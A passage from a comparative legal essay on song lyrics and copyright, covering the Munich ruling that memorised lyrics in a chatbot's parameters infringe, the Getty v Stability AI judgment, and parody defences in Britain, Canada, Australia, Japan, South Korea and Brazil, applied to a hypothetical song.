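This objection draws on a case in which the Court of Justice refused copyright to the taste of a spreadable cheese, because a protected work must be identifiable with precision and objectivity. The judges pointed out that the cheese case was about what counts as a work. Nobody doubts that "Atemlos" is a work, and the Court of Justice has never said that each copy of a work must be separable from the data around it.

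OpenAI objected that the model's parameters contain no probabilities for any sequence of words until a user types a prompt. The model calculates them afresh each time, so on this view the lyric first exists in the reply. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* similarly argues that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, even though the model contains no physical copy. Wyczik also thinks the ruling undermines the text and data mining exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* likewise argues that the court misunderstood how machine learning works.

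A prompt that contains only a song's title cannot supply the rest of the lyric, so the information needed to reproduce it must be somewhere in the model's parameters, even though the critics are right that a model does not store each song as a separate entry, as a database would. The MP3 comparison fits in this respect but is weaker on reliability, because an MP3 plays the same recording every time, whereas a chatbot may return a correct chorus one day and an invented one the next. The court did not say how often a model must get a lyric right before its parameters count as a copy, which would matter for a song the model reproduces once in a thousand attempts.

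### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had sued over the use of its pictures in training. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claims about training and output, partly because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which Stability could not lawfully bring into the country.

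The judge rejected that claim. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, she looked at the data as stored in the model and concluded that the weights are a separate kind of record, created during training, which neither stores nor reproduces the works. The Munich judges had looked mainly at the model's output.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence was different. Getty argued that a model made by copying is an infringing copy even if it no longer contains the pictures, and did not try to prove that the model had memorised particular photographs. GEMA proved that simple questions could retrieve its lyrics. An English judge with GEMA's evidence might find that some weights do store a work, although OpenAI could quote the *Getty* judgment's general description of weights in its defence. The judge later gave Getty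 permission to appeal on its infringing-copy argument.

### The appeal and the Court of Justice

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court (case number 6 U 3662/25 e). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de, and no decision had become public by early December. OpenAI had estimated a wait of about 18 months for a hearing, which would put the hearing in spring 2027. Meanwhile, the Regional Court has applied the same reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, as Conventus Law reports.

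GEMA asked the Munich judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, but they refused because they considered the law clear. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, notes that the judges also pointed to a Hungarian case already before the Court, *Like Company v. Google*, which they expected to produce a well-founded ruling on AI training.

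*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* may not settle how the mining exception applies to AI training. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used its articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training. Nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right at issue covers only online uses. If the Court agrees, the Munich appeal judges will have to interpret the exception themselves or refer their own questions.

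Szpunar did give a view on training in case the Court wants one. He thinks training involves copying, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it and the three-step test does not require a stricter reading of that exception. This view would help AI companies in most disputes over training, but a general rule about training may not excuse a model that can repeat a whole lyric. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on questions the case did not raise were provisional.

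His advice on chatbot answers is more specific. Gemini can fetch web articles while it composes a reply. According to *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether this infringes the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer goes beyond the facts and recognisably reuses the article's wording, so that the user no longer needs the original. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

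A chatbot that looks up a song on a lyric site and displays every word gives users little reason to visit the site. But Szpunar's test concerns press publishers, and it is harder to meet than the Munich test for songwriters, because fifteen words of "Männer" are recognisable but hardly replace the song. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had only begun its deliberations when he delivered it.

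### The copy and near-copies

In the case of the copy, the company behind the chatbot infringes Marlow's copyright twice under the Munich ruling, by storing her four lines in its model and by reproducing them in the chatbot's reply. The mining exception excuses neither act. The user who posts the lines on a web page commits a separate infringement. In England, *Getty* would make it hard for Marlow to sue over the weights, but it would not prevent a claim over the reply, because the words on the screen are a copy of her lyric whether or not the weights contain one.

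A near-copy is no safer in Germany. If the chatbot gets Marlow's first two lines right and invents the other two, it still reproduces 21 words, more than the court protected in "Männer", and any reader who knows the song would recognise them. If only "the last tram home" survived, she would probably have no claim, because the phrase is too ordinary. Her full opening line is harder to judge. At ten words, it is shorter than any passage the Munich court assessed, but describing a tram as "a lantern full of rain" is the kind of creative choice the judges looked for.

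The ruling on parameters could also affect a company whose chatbot writes a lawful parody. If the user gives only the title and the parody still reuses Marlow's lines, the model has probably memorised at least part of her song. Marlow could then have a claim against the company over the lines its model retains, even if she has none over the parody.

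## Fair dealing for parody in Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain, Canada and Australia allow some unlicensed copying through fair dealing, a defence that covers only the purposes listed in each country's statute. All three statutes now include parody, but the defendant must also show that the copying was fair. The defendant lost the best-known parody case in each country.

### A listed purpose, then fairness

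When a defendant claims fair dealing, the court first decides whether the work was used for a purpose listed in the statute, and only then whether the use was fair. An American judge goes straight to fairness, because the purposes listed in section 107 are only examples.

The parody provisions are all fairly recent:

| Country | Provision | Added | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Section 30A, Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 | 1 October 2014 | "caricature, parody or pastiche" |
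| Canada | Section 29, Copyright Act | 2012 | "research, private study, education, parody or satire" |
| Australia | Section 41A, Copyright Act 1968 | 2006 | "parody or satire" |

Each section provides that fair dealing for these purposes does not infringe copyright, and none of the three Acts defines parody or satire.

Parodists had little protection before parody was added to the list of fair dealing purposes. Early twentieth-century English judges sometimes excused a burlesque if its writer had put enough mental labour into it to produce something original, but stricter decisions in the 1980s nearly ended this practice. In a Canadian case between the tyre maker Michelin and a trade union, the judge refused to treat parody as a form of criticism, which was already on the list. Australia's Attorney-General, Philip Ruddock, introduced section 41A to support the country's "fine tradition of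 satire".

Courts decide objectively whether a use was for a listed purpose. English judges read "for the purpose of" to mean something like "as part of an exercise in", so a writer cannot satisfy the test just by sincerely believing that a lyric is a parody. The writer's motives matter more when the court decides whether the use was fair.

### A dinner show in Britain

The main British decision on section 30A is *Shazam Productions Ltd v Only Fools The Dining Experience Ltd & Ors* (2022), from the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court. The defendants ran a dinner show in which actors played characters from *Only Fools and Horses*, a television comedy about the London market trader Del Boy and his brother Rodney. The show was set at an imaginary pub quiz and used the characters' catchphrases and life stories. Shazam, a company owned by the family of the comedy's writer, John Sullivan, sued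 the defendants, who argued that the show was a parody or a pastiche.

John Kimbell QC, sitting as a deputy judge, began with the EU definition of parody from *Deckmyn*. Read literally, that definition would cover almost any unlicensed sequel to a comedy, because the borrowed material is already funny. Kimbell therefore held that a parody must also express an opinion, either about the work it borrows from or about something else, such as a politician. The dinner show expressed no such opinion, and its humour came from Sullivan's own jokes.

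Kimbell held that a pastiche either imitates the style of another work or combines several existing works in a medley, and that it must be noticeably different from the originals. He took this largely from an article by the legal scholar Emily Hudson, who thinks pastiche could cover mash-ups, fan fiction and music sampling. Kimbell accepted that it might, but he warned that a very broad reading would turn section 30A into a general fair use rule. The dinner show was not a pastiche either, because it had only moved the characters into a new setting.

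The defendants would have lost on fairness anyway. The most important factor in English law is whether the use competes with the owner's exploitation of the work, followed by whether the work was already public and how much the user took. The dinner show copied the main characters in full, and the Sullivan family had invested in a stage musical of its own. Moderate borrowing that does not compete with the owner is likely to be fair, especially if the user is engaging in political controversy. Guidance from Britain's Intellectual Property Office gives the example of a comedian who uses a few lines of a song in a sketch.

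British law may now diverge from EU law on pastiche. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, British courts may consider judgments that the EU's Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, such as *Pelham II*, its 2026 ruling on pastiche, but don't have to follow them. *Deckmyn* is older and still binds trial judges, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from it.

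*Pelham II* requires a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with the earlier work, but Kimbell's definition doesn't. A medley without such a dialogue could therefore be a pastiche in Britain but not in the EU. Kimbell's definition excludes a reply written in a completely different style from the original song, though the reply could be a pastiche in the EU. Other High Court judges could prefer the EU approach, since Kimbell's decision doesn't bind them. He did count the lack of any artistic dialogue against the dinner show when he assessed fairness.

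Section 30A is an exception to copyright only, so a parodist who satisfies it may still face a claim under the author's moral rights. For example, a songwriter could lose the copyright claim and still argue that a rewritten lyric damages her reputation. *Pastiche* (2023), a guide to how a British court would approach the exception, puts moral rights last in the analysis.

### Canada's six fairness factors

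Canadian courts take their approach to fairness from a case about photocopying. The Law Society of Upper Canada, which regulates lawyers in Ontario, ran a library that copied legal materials for lawyers on request, and several publishers sued. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin called fair dealing a "user's right" that courts must not interpret restrictively. The court approved six factors for judging fairness:

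1. the purpose of the dealing, including the user's real motive;
2. its character, such as whether the user distributed many copies;
3. the amount taken and its importance;
4. whether the user had alternatives to copying the work;
5. the nature of the work, such as whether it was confidential;
6. the effect on the work, including competition with the original.

D'Agostino (2007), in *Healing Fair Dealing*, found these factors more flexible than the American ones. They are also more generous to users than the English approach on market effect, which McLachlin described as important but neither the only factor nor the most important one. She also considered the availability of a licence irrelevant, because an owner could otherwise defeat the defence by offering one.

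The alternatives factor is less helpful to satirists, because reproducing a work counts against them if their criticism would be just as effective without the copying.

Canada added parody and satire to its list of fair dealing purposes in the *Copyright Modernization Act* of 2012. A court first applied the parody exception when United Airlines sued Jeremy Cooperstock, an engineering professor in Montreal, for infringing its trademarks and copyright. Cooperstock ran Untied.com, a website that collected complaints about the airline. He had copied its logo and the layout of its home page, and put a frown on its globe symbol.

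In *United Airlines, Inc. c. Cooperstock* (2018), which the Federal Court of Canada decided in June 2017, Justice Michael Phelan adopted the *Deckmyn* definition of parody. He added that a parody may mock something other than the work it borrows from, and gave the example of a well-known song reused to ridicule "another entity entirely". Phelan accepted that the website Untied.com was a parody because it evoked United's website, differed from it and mocked the airline.

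Cooperstock lost on fairness. Phelan found that Cooperstock's real purpose was to "defame or punish" United rather than to be funny. Cooperstock had copied the whole home page and made the result available to anyone online. In a passage quoted in VIATEC's *United Airlines v Cooperstock has lessons for persons establishing complaint websites*, Phelan questioned why Cooperstock had needed to copy so much. The site resembled United's closely enough to confuse some passengers, and Phelan doubted that a work can be a parody if its audience doesn't realise it is a spoof. *First application of the Canadian parody exception*, an academic note on the case, attributes the exception's failure to this confusion.

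Phelan's reasoning looks inconsistent. He accepted that the site mocked United, which was enough to make it a parody, but then counted its hostility against Cooperstock when he considered fairness. People who mock a company usually want to embarrass it. If other judges follow him, an angry parody will be harder to defend in Canada than an affectionate one. The point about confusion should matter less for lyrics, because people who know a song are unlikely to mistake a comic version for the original.

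### Canada's exception for user-generated content

Canada also has an exception that does not depend on parody or satire. Section 29.21 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) lets an individual use a published work to create a new one and share the result, including on platforms such as YouTube. The use must be solely non-commercial. The individual must name the source where that is reasonable, and must have reasonable grounds to believe the copy they worked from did not infringe copyright. The new work must not substantially harm the market for the old one or act as a substitute for it.

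The Canadian exception covers much of what fans do with songs. A serious rewrite or a mash-up can qualify even if it isn't funny or critical and doesn't respond to anything. Britain and Australia have no equivalent.

A generated lyric may not qualify, however, because section 29.21 requires a new work "in which copyright subsists". In *CCH*, the Supreme Court held that copyright protects a work only if its author exercised more than trivial skill and judgment. A user who types one short request and posts the reply may not meet that standard. The condition about the source copy could also be hard to meet if the chatbot supplied the borrowed lines from its training data, since the user would have to explain why they thought that copy was lawful.

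### Clive Palmer's campaign song

The leading Australian case is about lyrics. In 2018 Clive Palmer, a businessman and founder of the United Australia Party, wanted to use "We're Not Gonna Take It", a 1984 hit by the American band Twisted Sister, in the party's election advertising. His agent asked Universal Music for a licence to record a version with different words. Universal quoted A$150,000 and insisted that the songwriter, Dee Snider, approve the advertisements. The agent refused to let Snider vet them and offered A$35,000, which Universal rejected.

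Palmer had the song recorded anyway. *Universal Music Publishing Pty Ltd v Palmer (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, describes how session musicians tried several versions of the chorus, starting with one almost identical to Snider's. In the version Palmer chose, "Australia" and "Aussies" replaced "we", and "cop it", Australian slang for putting up with something, replaced "take it". The rest of the chorus stayed much the same. The main line still appeared three times, with "No" before the second and "anymore" after the third. Television stations broadcast the advertisements that used the song more than 18,600 times.

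Palmer testified that he had written the words at home while "deep in contemplation", and later traced them to a scene in the film *Network*. Justice Anna Katzmann did not believe him. She accepted that Snider had not invented the phrase "we're not gonna take it", also the title of a song by The Who. In an earlier case, another Australian judge had held that the line "love is in the air" was not original and so was not a substantial part of its lyric. But Palmer had taken an entire chorus, including its pattern of repetition and growing emphasis. Katzmann held that this was a substantial part of Snider's lyrics and that the new words made no real difference to an Australian audience.

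Palmer relied on satire as his defence, arguing that the advertisements ridiculed rival politicians. He did not claim to be parodying Twisted Sister. Katzmann reviewed 19 videos and found that nearly all simply protested about matters such as taxes, drought and electricity prices. The one possible exception showed the politician Barnaby Joyce, who had turned out to hold New Zealand citizenship, with the caption "New Zealander of the Year".

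Even there, the joke came from the picture and caption, not the song. Section 41A requires that the copyright work itself be used for parody or satire, but Palmer had used Snider's chorus to rally voters. Katzmann contrasted this with a video made after the Iraq war in which George W. Bush and Tony Blair appear to sing "Endless Love". In that video, the song itself makes their relationship look ridiculous.

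Palmer also failed on fairness. Section 41A lists no factors for deciding it, so Katzmann used those the Australian Act gives for research and study. They resemble the American factors but add whether the user could have obtained the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary price. Palmer could have licensed the song. He took its best-known part, changed a few words without changing the message, and risked making the song less attractive to other licensees by associating it with his party.

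Katzmann did accept some of Palmer's arguments. She agreed that his version was no substitute for the original recording, that a political advertisement can be satire, and that the quality of the satire doesn't matter. She also agreed that asking for a licence first doesn't make an otherwise fair use unfair.

She ordered Palmer to pay A$1.5 million, ten times Universal's original quote. According to Ashurst, a law firm, A$500,000 of this was for a hypothetical licence. The other A$1 million was additional damages. Davies (2021) explains that these depend on factors such as how flagrant the infringement was and the need to deter others. Palmer had argued that he owed only a nominal sum because he would never have agreed to Universal's terms.

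Campaigners can still succeed under section 41A. Less than two months later, the same court ruled largely in favour of Greenpeace, which had used the energy company AGL's logo in a campaign against it. Mondaq's *Copyright infringement permitted for the purpose of parody or satire* reports that AGL won only over some social media posts and photographs of placards, and received no damages. Unlike Palmer, who had used Snider's song as a jingle, Greenpeace had used the logo to criticise its owner.

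### The effect of listing satire

Because Canadian and Australian law list satire as a fair dealing purpose, a satirist in either country does not have to show that the joke is about the borrowed work. Charles DeVore, who lost in the United States after rewriting a Don Henley song to mock a senator, would have met the purpose requirement in both countries. He would probably have met it in Britain too, because Kimbell's definition of parody allows any target.

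DeVore would still have had to show that his use was fair, and he might well have lost because he kept most of Henley's words. A Canadian judge could ask whether he needed the song to make his point, and an Australian judge could ask whether he could have licensed it. When the Australian government added satire to the Act, it explained that such a use "should also not be unfair in its effects for the copyright owner".

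American judges raise similar objections to satire, but these matter less under fair dealing, which already accepts satire as a legitimate reason to borrow. The court still decides whether the particular satirist borrowed too much or did too much harm.

### Where the three countries differ on the six lyrics

If a person had written the six lyrics and posted them for free, the results for the copy, the parody and the style lyric would probably be the same in Britain, Canada and Australia. The copy infringes in all three because it serves none of the purposes listed in their fair dealing exceptions. Canada's user-generated content exception does not cover it either, since the user has created nothing new. The style lyric needs no defence because it takes no substantial part of Marlow's song.

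The parody should be lawful in all three countries because its purpose is clear and it does not compete with Marlow's song. It is also gentle enough that even a judge who agreed with Phelan would have trouble finding that the writer wanted to punish Marlow.

The satire of the transport minister has a purpose listed in Canadian and Australian law, and it counts as a parody in Britain. Unlike in Palmer's lyrics, the mockery is in the new words, in which the minister counts his savings at each stop and says goodnight from a limousine. The use is probably fair too. Its political subject helps in Britain. In Canada, Marlow could argue that the writer didn't need her song, but a joke about cutting the last tram depends on readers remembering a romantic song about it. The result is least certain in Australia, where the defence would be weaker if her publisher readily licensed such rewrites.

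The three countries differ most over the tribute. It is neither parody nor satire, so in Australia it probably infringes. In Canada it fits section 29.21 well because the fan is an individual, makes no money, names Marlow and does not replace her song. To be allowed in Britain, it would have to be a pastiche. The fan imitates Marlow's style but also takes some of her phrases, and Kimbell distinguished between imitating a style and borrowing content. A judge persuaded by *Pelham II*, which mentions tributes, would be more likely to accept the tribute as pastiche.

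The mash-up probably infringes in Australia for the same reason as the tribute, but it has a better chance in Britain than in the United States or the EU. It is a medley of existing works, which is one of Kimbell's two kinds of pastiche. Fairness would be harder to show, because the mash-up uses half of Marlow's song unchanged. In Canada, the result depends on whether the writer has created a new work. Under *CCH*, copyright protects an original arrangement of existing material but not a purely mechanical one, and alternating the lines of two short songs may be too simple to qualify.

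The Canadian results for the tribute and the mash-up could therefore change if a chatbot writes them. Britain has a rule that grants copyright even in computer-generated works with no human author. The British government proposed abolishing this rule in a consultation that closed in February 2025. The change would affect whether anyone owns a generated lyric, but not Marlow's claim against the person who posts it.

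## Parody in Japan, South Korea and Brazil

Japan has no parody exception, so parodists have to rely on a narrow rule about quotation. South Korea depended on a similar rule until 2012, when a general fair use clause close to the American one came into force. Brazil's copyright act explicitly permits parody on two conditions. In all three countries, songwriters also have a moral right of integrity, which lets them object to changes in their work. In Japan and South Korea, this right is often a bigger obstacle for parodists than the economic rights.

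### The moral right of integrity

Marlow could still object in her own name to a comic version of "Last Tram Home" under the right of integrity, even if her publisher licensed it or a court held that it fell within an exception to the economic rights. The Japanese and Korean acts both provide that these exceptions do not affect moral rights.

The strength of the right varies by country. Brazil's version, in Article 24 of Presidência da República's *Lei nº 9.610, de 19 de fevereiro de 1998* (1998), resembles the Berne Convention's and covers changes that could damage the work or the author's reputation or honour. Article 20 of the Japanese act and Article 13 of the Korean act are stricter because the author doesn't have to prove harm. Both have exceptions, including one for changes that are unavoidable given the nature of the work and how it is used. American songwriters have no equivalent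 right, since the federal moral rights statute covers only certain works of visual art.

These differences matter because every parody changes its source. Where the author must prove harm, a parodist can argue that nobody blames the songwriter for a joke someone else obviously wrote. In Japan and South Korea, that argument may not be enough, because changing the work can itself be a violation.

### Quotation in Japan and the Parody Montage case

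Article 32 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people quote a published work for purposes such as news reporting, criticism or research, if they follow fair practice and quote no more than the purpose justifies. Parodists have tried to use this rule, but the court in the leading case ruled against the parodist.

Yoshikazu Shirakawa took a colour photograph of six skiers leaving tracks down a snowy slope. The artist Mad Amano cropped a copy from a calendar, printed it in black and white and put a huge tyre at the top of the slope, so that the ski tracks looked like tyre marks. Amano published the montage in 1970, and Shirakawa sued for violation of his moral rights. The Tokyo High Court ruled for Amano. It found that he was criticising the photograph and satirising modern life, and that he needed part of the photograph to do so.

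The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon the case concerning the meaning of citation in Article 30* (1980), usually called the Parody Montage decision, overturned that ruling. The decision set two conditions for quotation under the previous copyright act, which courts later applied to Article 32. The audience must be able to clearly distinguish the quoted work from the work that quotes it, and the quoted work must be subordinate. Shirakawa's photograph was not subordinate in the montage. The judges added that a quotation must not violate the author's moral rights.

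To decide whether Amano had violated Shirakawa's right of integrity, the judges asked whether a viewer could "directly perceive" the essential characteristics of the original in the new work. A viewer could still see Shirakawa's skiers and slope at a glance, so they found a violation. The judges did not dispute that the montage was a parody or that it expressed different ideas from the photograph, but neither fact changed their decision.

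A parody works only if the audience recognises the original, but under this test that recognition probably makes it infringing. Justice Shoichi Tamaki acknowledged the problem in a supplementary opinion. He accepted that parody has value and that a parodist can hardly expect the author's consent, but he thought judges could not override the author's moral right without a clear basis in the statute. He suggested that Amano could have taken his own photograph in imitation of Shirakawa's and added the tyre to it.

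Tamaki based part of his argument on the nature of photographs, which a montage has to reproduce exactly. Lyricists have more freedom because they can echo a line without repeating it. But the main judgment did not limit its test to photographs, and the Tokyo High Court (2002) applied the same test to music. Katsuhisa Hattori's song "Kinenju" had a melody similar to Asei Kobayashi's earlier "Doko Made mo Iko". The judges held that listeners could directly perceive the essential characteristics of the earlier tune in the later one, and awarded Kobayashi 6 million yen. Writing many new words therefore does not necessarily protect a parodist from liability. According to the Monolith Law Office, a parody with original expression of its own may avoid infringing the right of reproduction and still infringe the right of adaptation.

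Japanese courts have since become more flexible about quotation. In 2010 the Intellectual Property High Court accepted small copies of paintings attached to certificates of authenticity, after considering the purpose of the copying and its effect on the owner. In a later dispute over posts that criticised a business and included its profile images, the court considered each post's purpose and content, according to the Monolith Law Office. These cases help critics who reproduce a work to discuss it. They are less useful to someone who rewrites it, because the act allows a person quoting a work to translate it but does not mention adapting it.

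A Japanese government working group considered a parody exception and in 2013 advised against legislating for the time being. Fan-made parodies are still common because many copyright owners tolerate them, but that tolerance gives the parodist no defence if an owner sues.

### Training on lyrics under Article 30-4

Japan is much more permissive about AI training. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 has let anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. Copying a million lyrics to train a model on how words tend to follow each other is this kind of analysis. The exception covers commercial developers and, unlike the EU's text and data mining exception, gives copyright owners no general right to opt out.

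Article 30-4 does not apply if enjoyment of the work is even one purpose of the use, or if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, considering the kind of work and how the developer uses it.

In March 2024 a subcommittee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs adopted guidance on both limits, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which does not bind the courts. A developer who further trains a model on a few works so that it will reproduce their creative expression has a purpose of enjoyment and needs permission. For example, a company could not rely on Article 30-4 to train a model on Marlow's songs so that it would reproduce her lines for fans. Training the model to imitate only her style would normally be lawful, since style is not protected expression.

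One example of unreasonable prejudice in the guidance is a developer copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A publisher that sells licenses to a collection of lyrics for machine learning could make a similar complaint if a developer copied the collection without paying. The guidance does not generally treat competition from works that share only a style as unreasonable prejudice, although some members of the subcommittee thought it could be in some circumstances. Most members therefore gave little support to the market dilution argument that music publishers are making in the United States.

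### Japanese guidance on AI output

Article 30-4 does not make a model's output lawful. Under the 2024 guidance, an AI-generated work infringes copyright if it meets the same two conditions as a human-made work. It must be similar to the protected expression of an existing work, and it must rely on that work rather than resemble it by coincidence.

Reliance is easy to establish if the user knew the song or put its words in the prompt. If the user didn't know the song but the model was trained on it, the guidance says a court would normally presume reliance. The company or user could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that technical safeguards prevent the model from reproducing the expression in its training data. If the user didn't know the song and the model wasn't trained on it, the similarity is a coincidence and nobody has infringed.

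According to the guidance, a model itself is not usually a copy, but it might be if it very readily generates expression similar to its training data. This is close to the Munich court's reasoning about memorised lyrics, although the agency treats such models as exceptional.

A company may therefore train a model lawfully on "Last Tram Home", but a parody the model writes may still infringe Marlow's rights. This is because nobody enjoys Marlow's words as a song during training, while people who read the parody enjoy both the new jokes and the old lines they recognise. Japanese law has no exception for that use. In the United States, the parody could be lawful and the training unlawful, because parody is usually fair use there and the publishers are still arguing that training on lyrics is not.

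A user in Japan may still generate a parody to enjoy at home, under the act's separate exception for private use, but posting it creates a legal risk.

### The "Come Back Home" case in South Korea

In 2001 the comic singer Lee Jae-soo released a version of "Come Back Home", a hit by the Korean pop star Seo Taiji, with altered lyrics and a deliberately clumsy performance. Seo applied for an injunction, and the Seoul District Court granted it on 1 November 2001.

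South Korea then had no general fair use clause. The judges considered parody under the quotation rule, which resembled Japan's, and accepted that parody could sometimes be lawful. However, they said that a parody inevitably conflicts with the author's right of integrity, so courts should allow it only as an exception and only where it leaves the essence of that right intact. The factors they listed included whether the new work criticises the original, its purpose, how much it takes and its effect on demand for the original.

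Lee argued that his version criticised a society that laughs at people who can't sing, and showed that an idol like Seo was only human. The judges replied that the law protects parody that comments on the work itself, not on society in general, and that they did not find this criticism in Lee's song. In their view, he had imitated the distinctive features of Seo's music just to get a laugh. He had also used the song commercially, taken more than his purpose required and possibly reduced its value.

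The dispute continued for years because the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects royalties for songwriters, kept collecting money for the parody. Seo obtained a separate injunction against the association in 2003, but the payments continued until 2006. In January 2013 the Seoul High Court ordered the association to pay him about 268 million won, then worth $253,000, according to HanCinema's *Seo Taiji wins 6-year copyright battle* (2013).

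### Whether Lee would win today

The general fair use clause, now Article 35-5 of the Korean act, came into force in March 2012 as Article 35-3. It allows a use that does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests, and it lists four factors for courts to consider, much like the American ones. *저작권법상 패러디에 관한 일 고찰* (*A Study on Parody under Copyright Law*), written soon after the clause was added, predicted that it would apply to parody.

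Lee's lawyers would now have a better starting point because they would not have to present a comic song as a quotation. They could point out that in 2016 the legislature removed the requirement that courts consider whether a use was commercial. They could also argue that nobody who wanted Seo's song would buy Lee's instead.

Even so, Lee would probably lose again. The judges in 2001 already considered most of the factors Article 35-5 now lists and decided nearly all of them against him. A court today could still consider the commercial release when assessing the purpose of the use. More importantly, the article limits only economic rights, so it doesn't remove the conflict with the right of integrity. Lee's best chance would be to persuade a court that his version did comment on "Come Back Home", much as 2 Live Crew's did on "Oh, Pretty Woman".

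Korean lawyers still distinguish parodies by their target. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* that satire or parody may count as criticism under the quotation rule. They think the defence is stronger if the use is non-commercial, takes only a small part of a well-known work and is unlikely to replace it. The law remains unsettled, so *An International Comparative Study on Parody as Fair Use in Copyright Law* (Yoon and Eune, 2025) proposes guidelines for parodists.

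Korean courts were willing to excuse some harmless uses even before the clause existed. Open Net Korea's *Copyright Society Ordered to Pay a User World's First Damages* (2014) describes how the royalty association had a parent's 53-second video of a five-year-old humming along to a pop song taken down. According to WILMap's summary, *Seoul High Court Decision 2010Na35260, October 13, 2010* (2010), the court held that the use was fair and made the association pay damages for an unjustified takedown request. The child was not rewriting the song, so the case offers little guidance on how much a parodist may change.

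### Brazil's Article 47

Article 47 of Brazil's 1998 copyright act allows paraphrases and parodies that are not "true reproductions" of the original work and do not discredit it. *O tratamento das paródias e paráfrases como exceção aos direitos autorais* (Dias and Vaz e Dias, 2025) describes a paraphrase as a restatement of a work's content in the writer's own words, and a parody as a distortion of the work to amuse or criticise.

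The first condition rules out parodies that are little more than copies. The second, on "discredit", has no equivalent in American fair use. If Brazilian courts interpreted that word broadly, a parodist who mocked the song itself would be at greater legal risk than one who used it to mock somebody else, the reverse of the American position.

In 2017 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, ruled for *Falha de São Paulo*, a website that parodied news from the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. The website's name changed one letter of "Folha" to make the word for "failure". The court found no violation of the newspaper's rights, so ridiculing a work or its publisher does not automatically count as discrediting it.

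Brazilian scholars disagree about how broadly to interpret such exceptions. Some insist on a strict reading because the exceptions depart from the author's exclusive rights. Dias and Vaz e Dias report that the Superior Court of Justice has favoured a broad reading since 2011, based on constitutional rights such as freedom of expression, and uses the three-step test to limit it.

### Tiririca's campaign song

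The leading Brazilian case on parody concerns "O Portão" ("The Gate"), a song by Roberto Carlos and Erasmo Carlos. The comedian and congressman Francisco Everardo Oliveira Silva, known as Tiririca, used its chorus without permission in his 2014 campaign. His advertisement imitated a beef commercial in which Roberto Carlos had appeared. According to Congresso em Foco, Tiririca wore white clothes and a slicked-back wig and smiled at the camera while holding a large steak on a fork.

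In the original song, the singer says he has come back to stay because "here is my place". A court document published by ConJur (2023) gives Tiririca's version, in which a voter promises to vote again and tells him that Brasília, the capital, is his place. The new opening drops one letter, changing "eu voltei" ("I came back") to "eu votei" ("I voted").

The music publisher EMI sued and won in São Paulo. The state court held that the altered lyric could not be a parody because it was not intended to be funny. It ordered Tiririca to pay 20 times the normal fee, according to Candu (2022), in *STJ decide sobre paródia de música de Erasmo e Roberto Carlos*.

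In November 2019 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) unanimously reversed that decision (REsp 1.810.440). According to the court's case-law bulletin (STJ, 2019), a parody may be a new interpretation of a work or an adaptation of it to a new context, and it need not have a humorous purpose. The public must be able to recognise the original without confusing the two. Nobody had alleged that the advertisement discredited "O Portão", and the judges said the advertisement's electoral purpose was irrelevant, as a commercial purpose would have been.

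EMI asked a larger panel of the same court to review the decision, arguing that it conflicted with a 2011 case in which the supermarket chain Carrefour had to pay for altering the song "Roda, Roda, Roda" in an advertisement. The larger panel rejected the appeal on 24 August 2022. Its official summary lists six conditions for a lawful parody:

1. it has some creativity of its own;
2. it does not harm the original work;
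3. it respects other people's dignity, privacy and image;
4. it respects the author's moral rights;
5. it passes the three-step test;
6. it has no commercial intent.

Tiririca's advertisement met all six conditions. The last one, which came from Justice Raul Araújo's additional reasoning, is hard to reconcile with the 2019 ruling that purpose does not matter. It also conflicts with a 2018 case in which the same court allowed an advertiser to parody part of a Vinícius de Moraes song. People who post a parody for free face little risk, but a group that sold one, as 2 Live Crew did, could not be sure of winning in Brazil. The STJ still relies on the 2022 ruling, and its 2025 digest of copyright decisions, *Edição n. 265*, cites the ruling for the three-step test.

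Charles DeVore in the United States and Clive Palmer in Australia both lost copyright cases after rewriting hit songs for their campaigns. Tiririca copied less than either of them, but the main difference is that the Brazilian judges did not ask why he needed that particular song or whether he could have bought a licence.

The publisher had sued only over the economic rights, so the case did not fully test what the songwriters themselves could do. After the 2022 ruling, Tiririca released another version of "O Portão" for his re-election campaign, and Roberto Carlos sued him personally, relying on his rights to his image and honour rather than on copyright. Candu reports that the judge refused an urgent order because freedom of expression should prevail and there was no apparent harm to the singer's image. The decision was only preliminary, but it suggests that Brazilian authors need evidence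 of real harm to stop a political joke.

### The six lyrics in the three countries

The table assumes, as before, that a person wrote each lyric and posted it for free.

| Lyric | Japan | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Infringes | Infringes | Infringes |
| Parody | Probably infringes | Probably lawful | Very probably lawful |
| Satire | Probably infringes | Probably infringes | Probably lawful |
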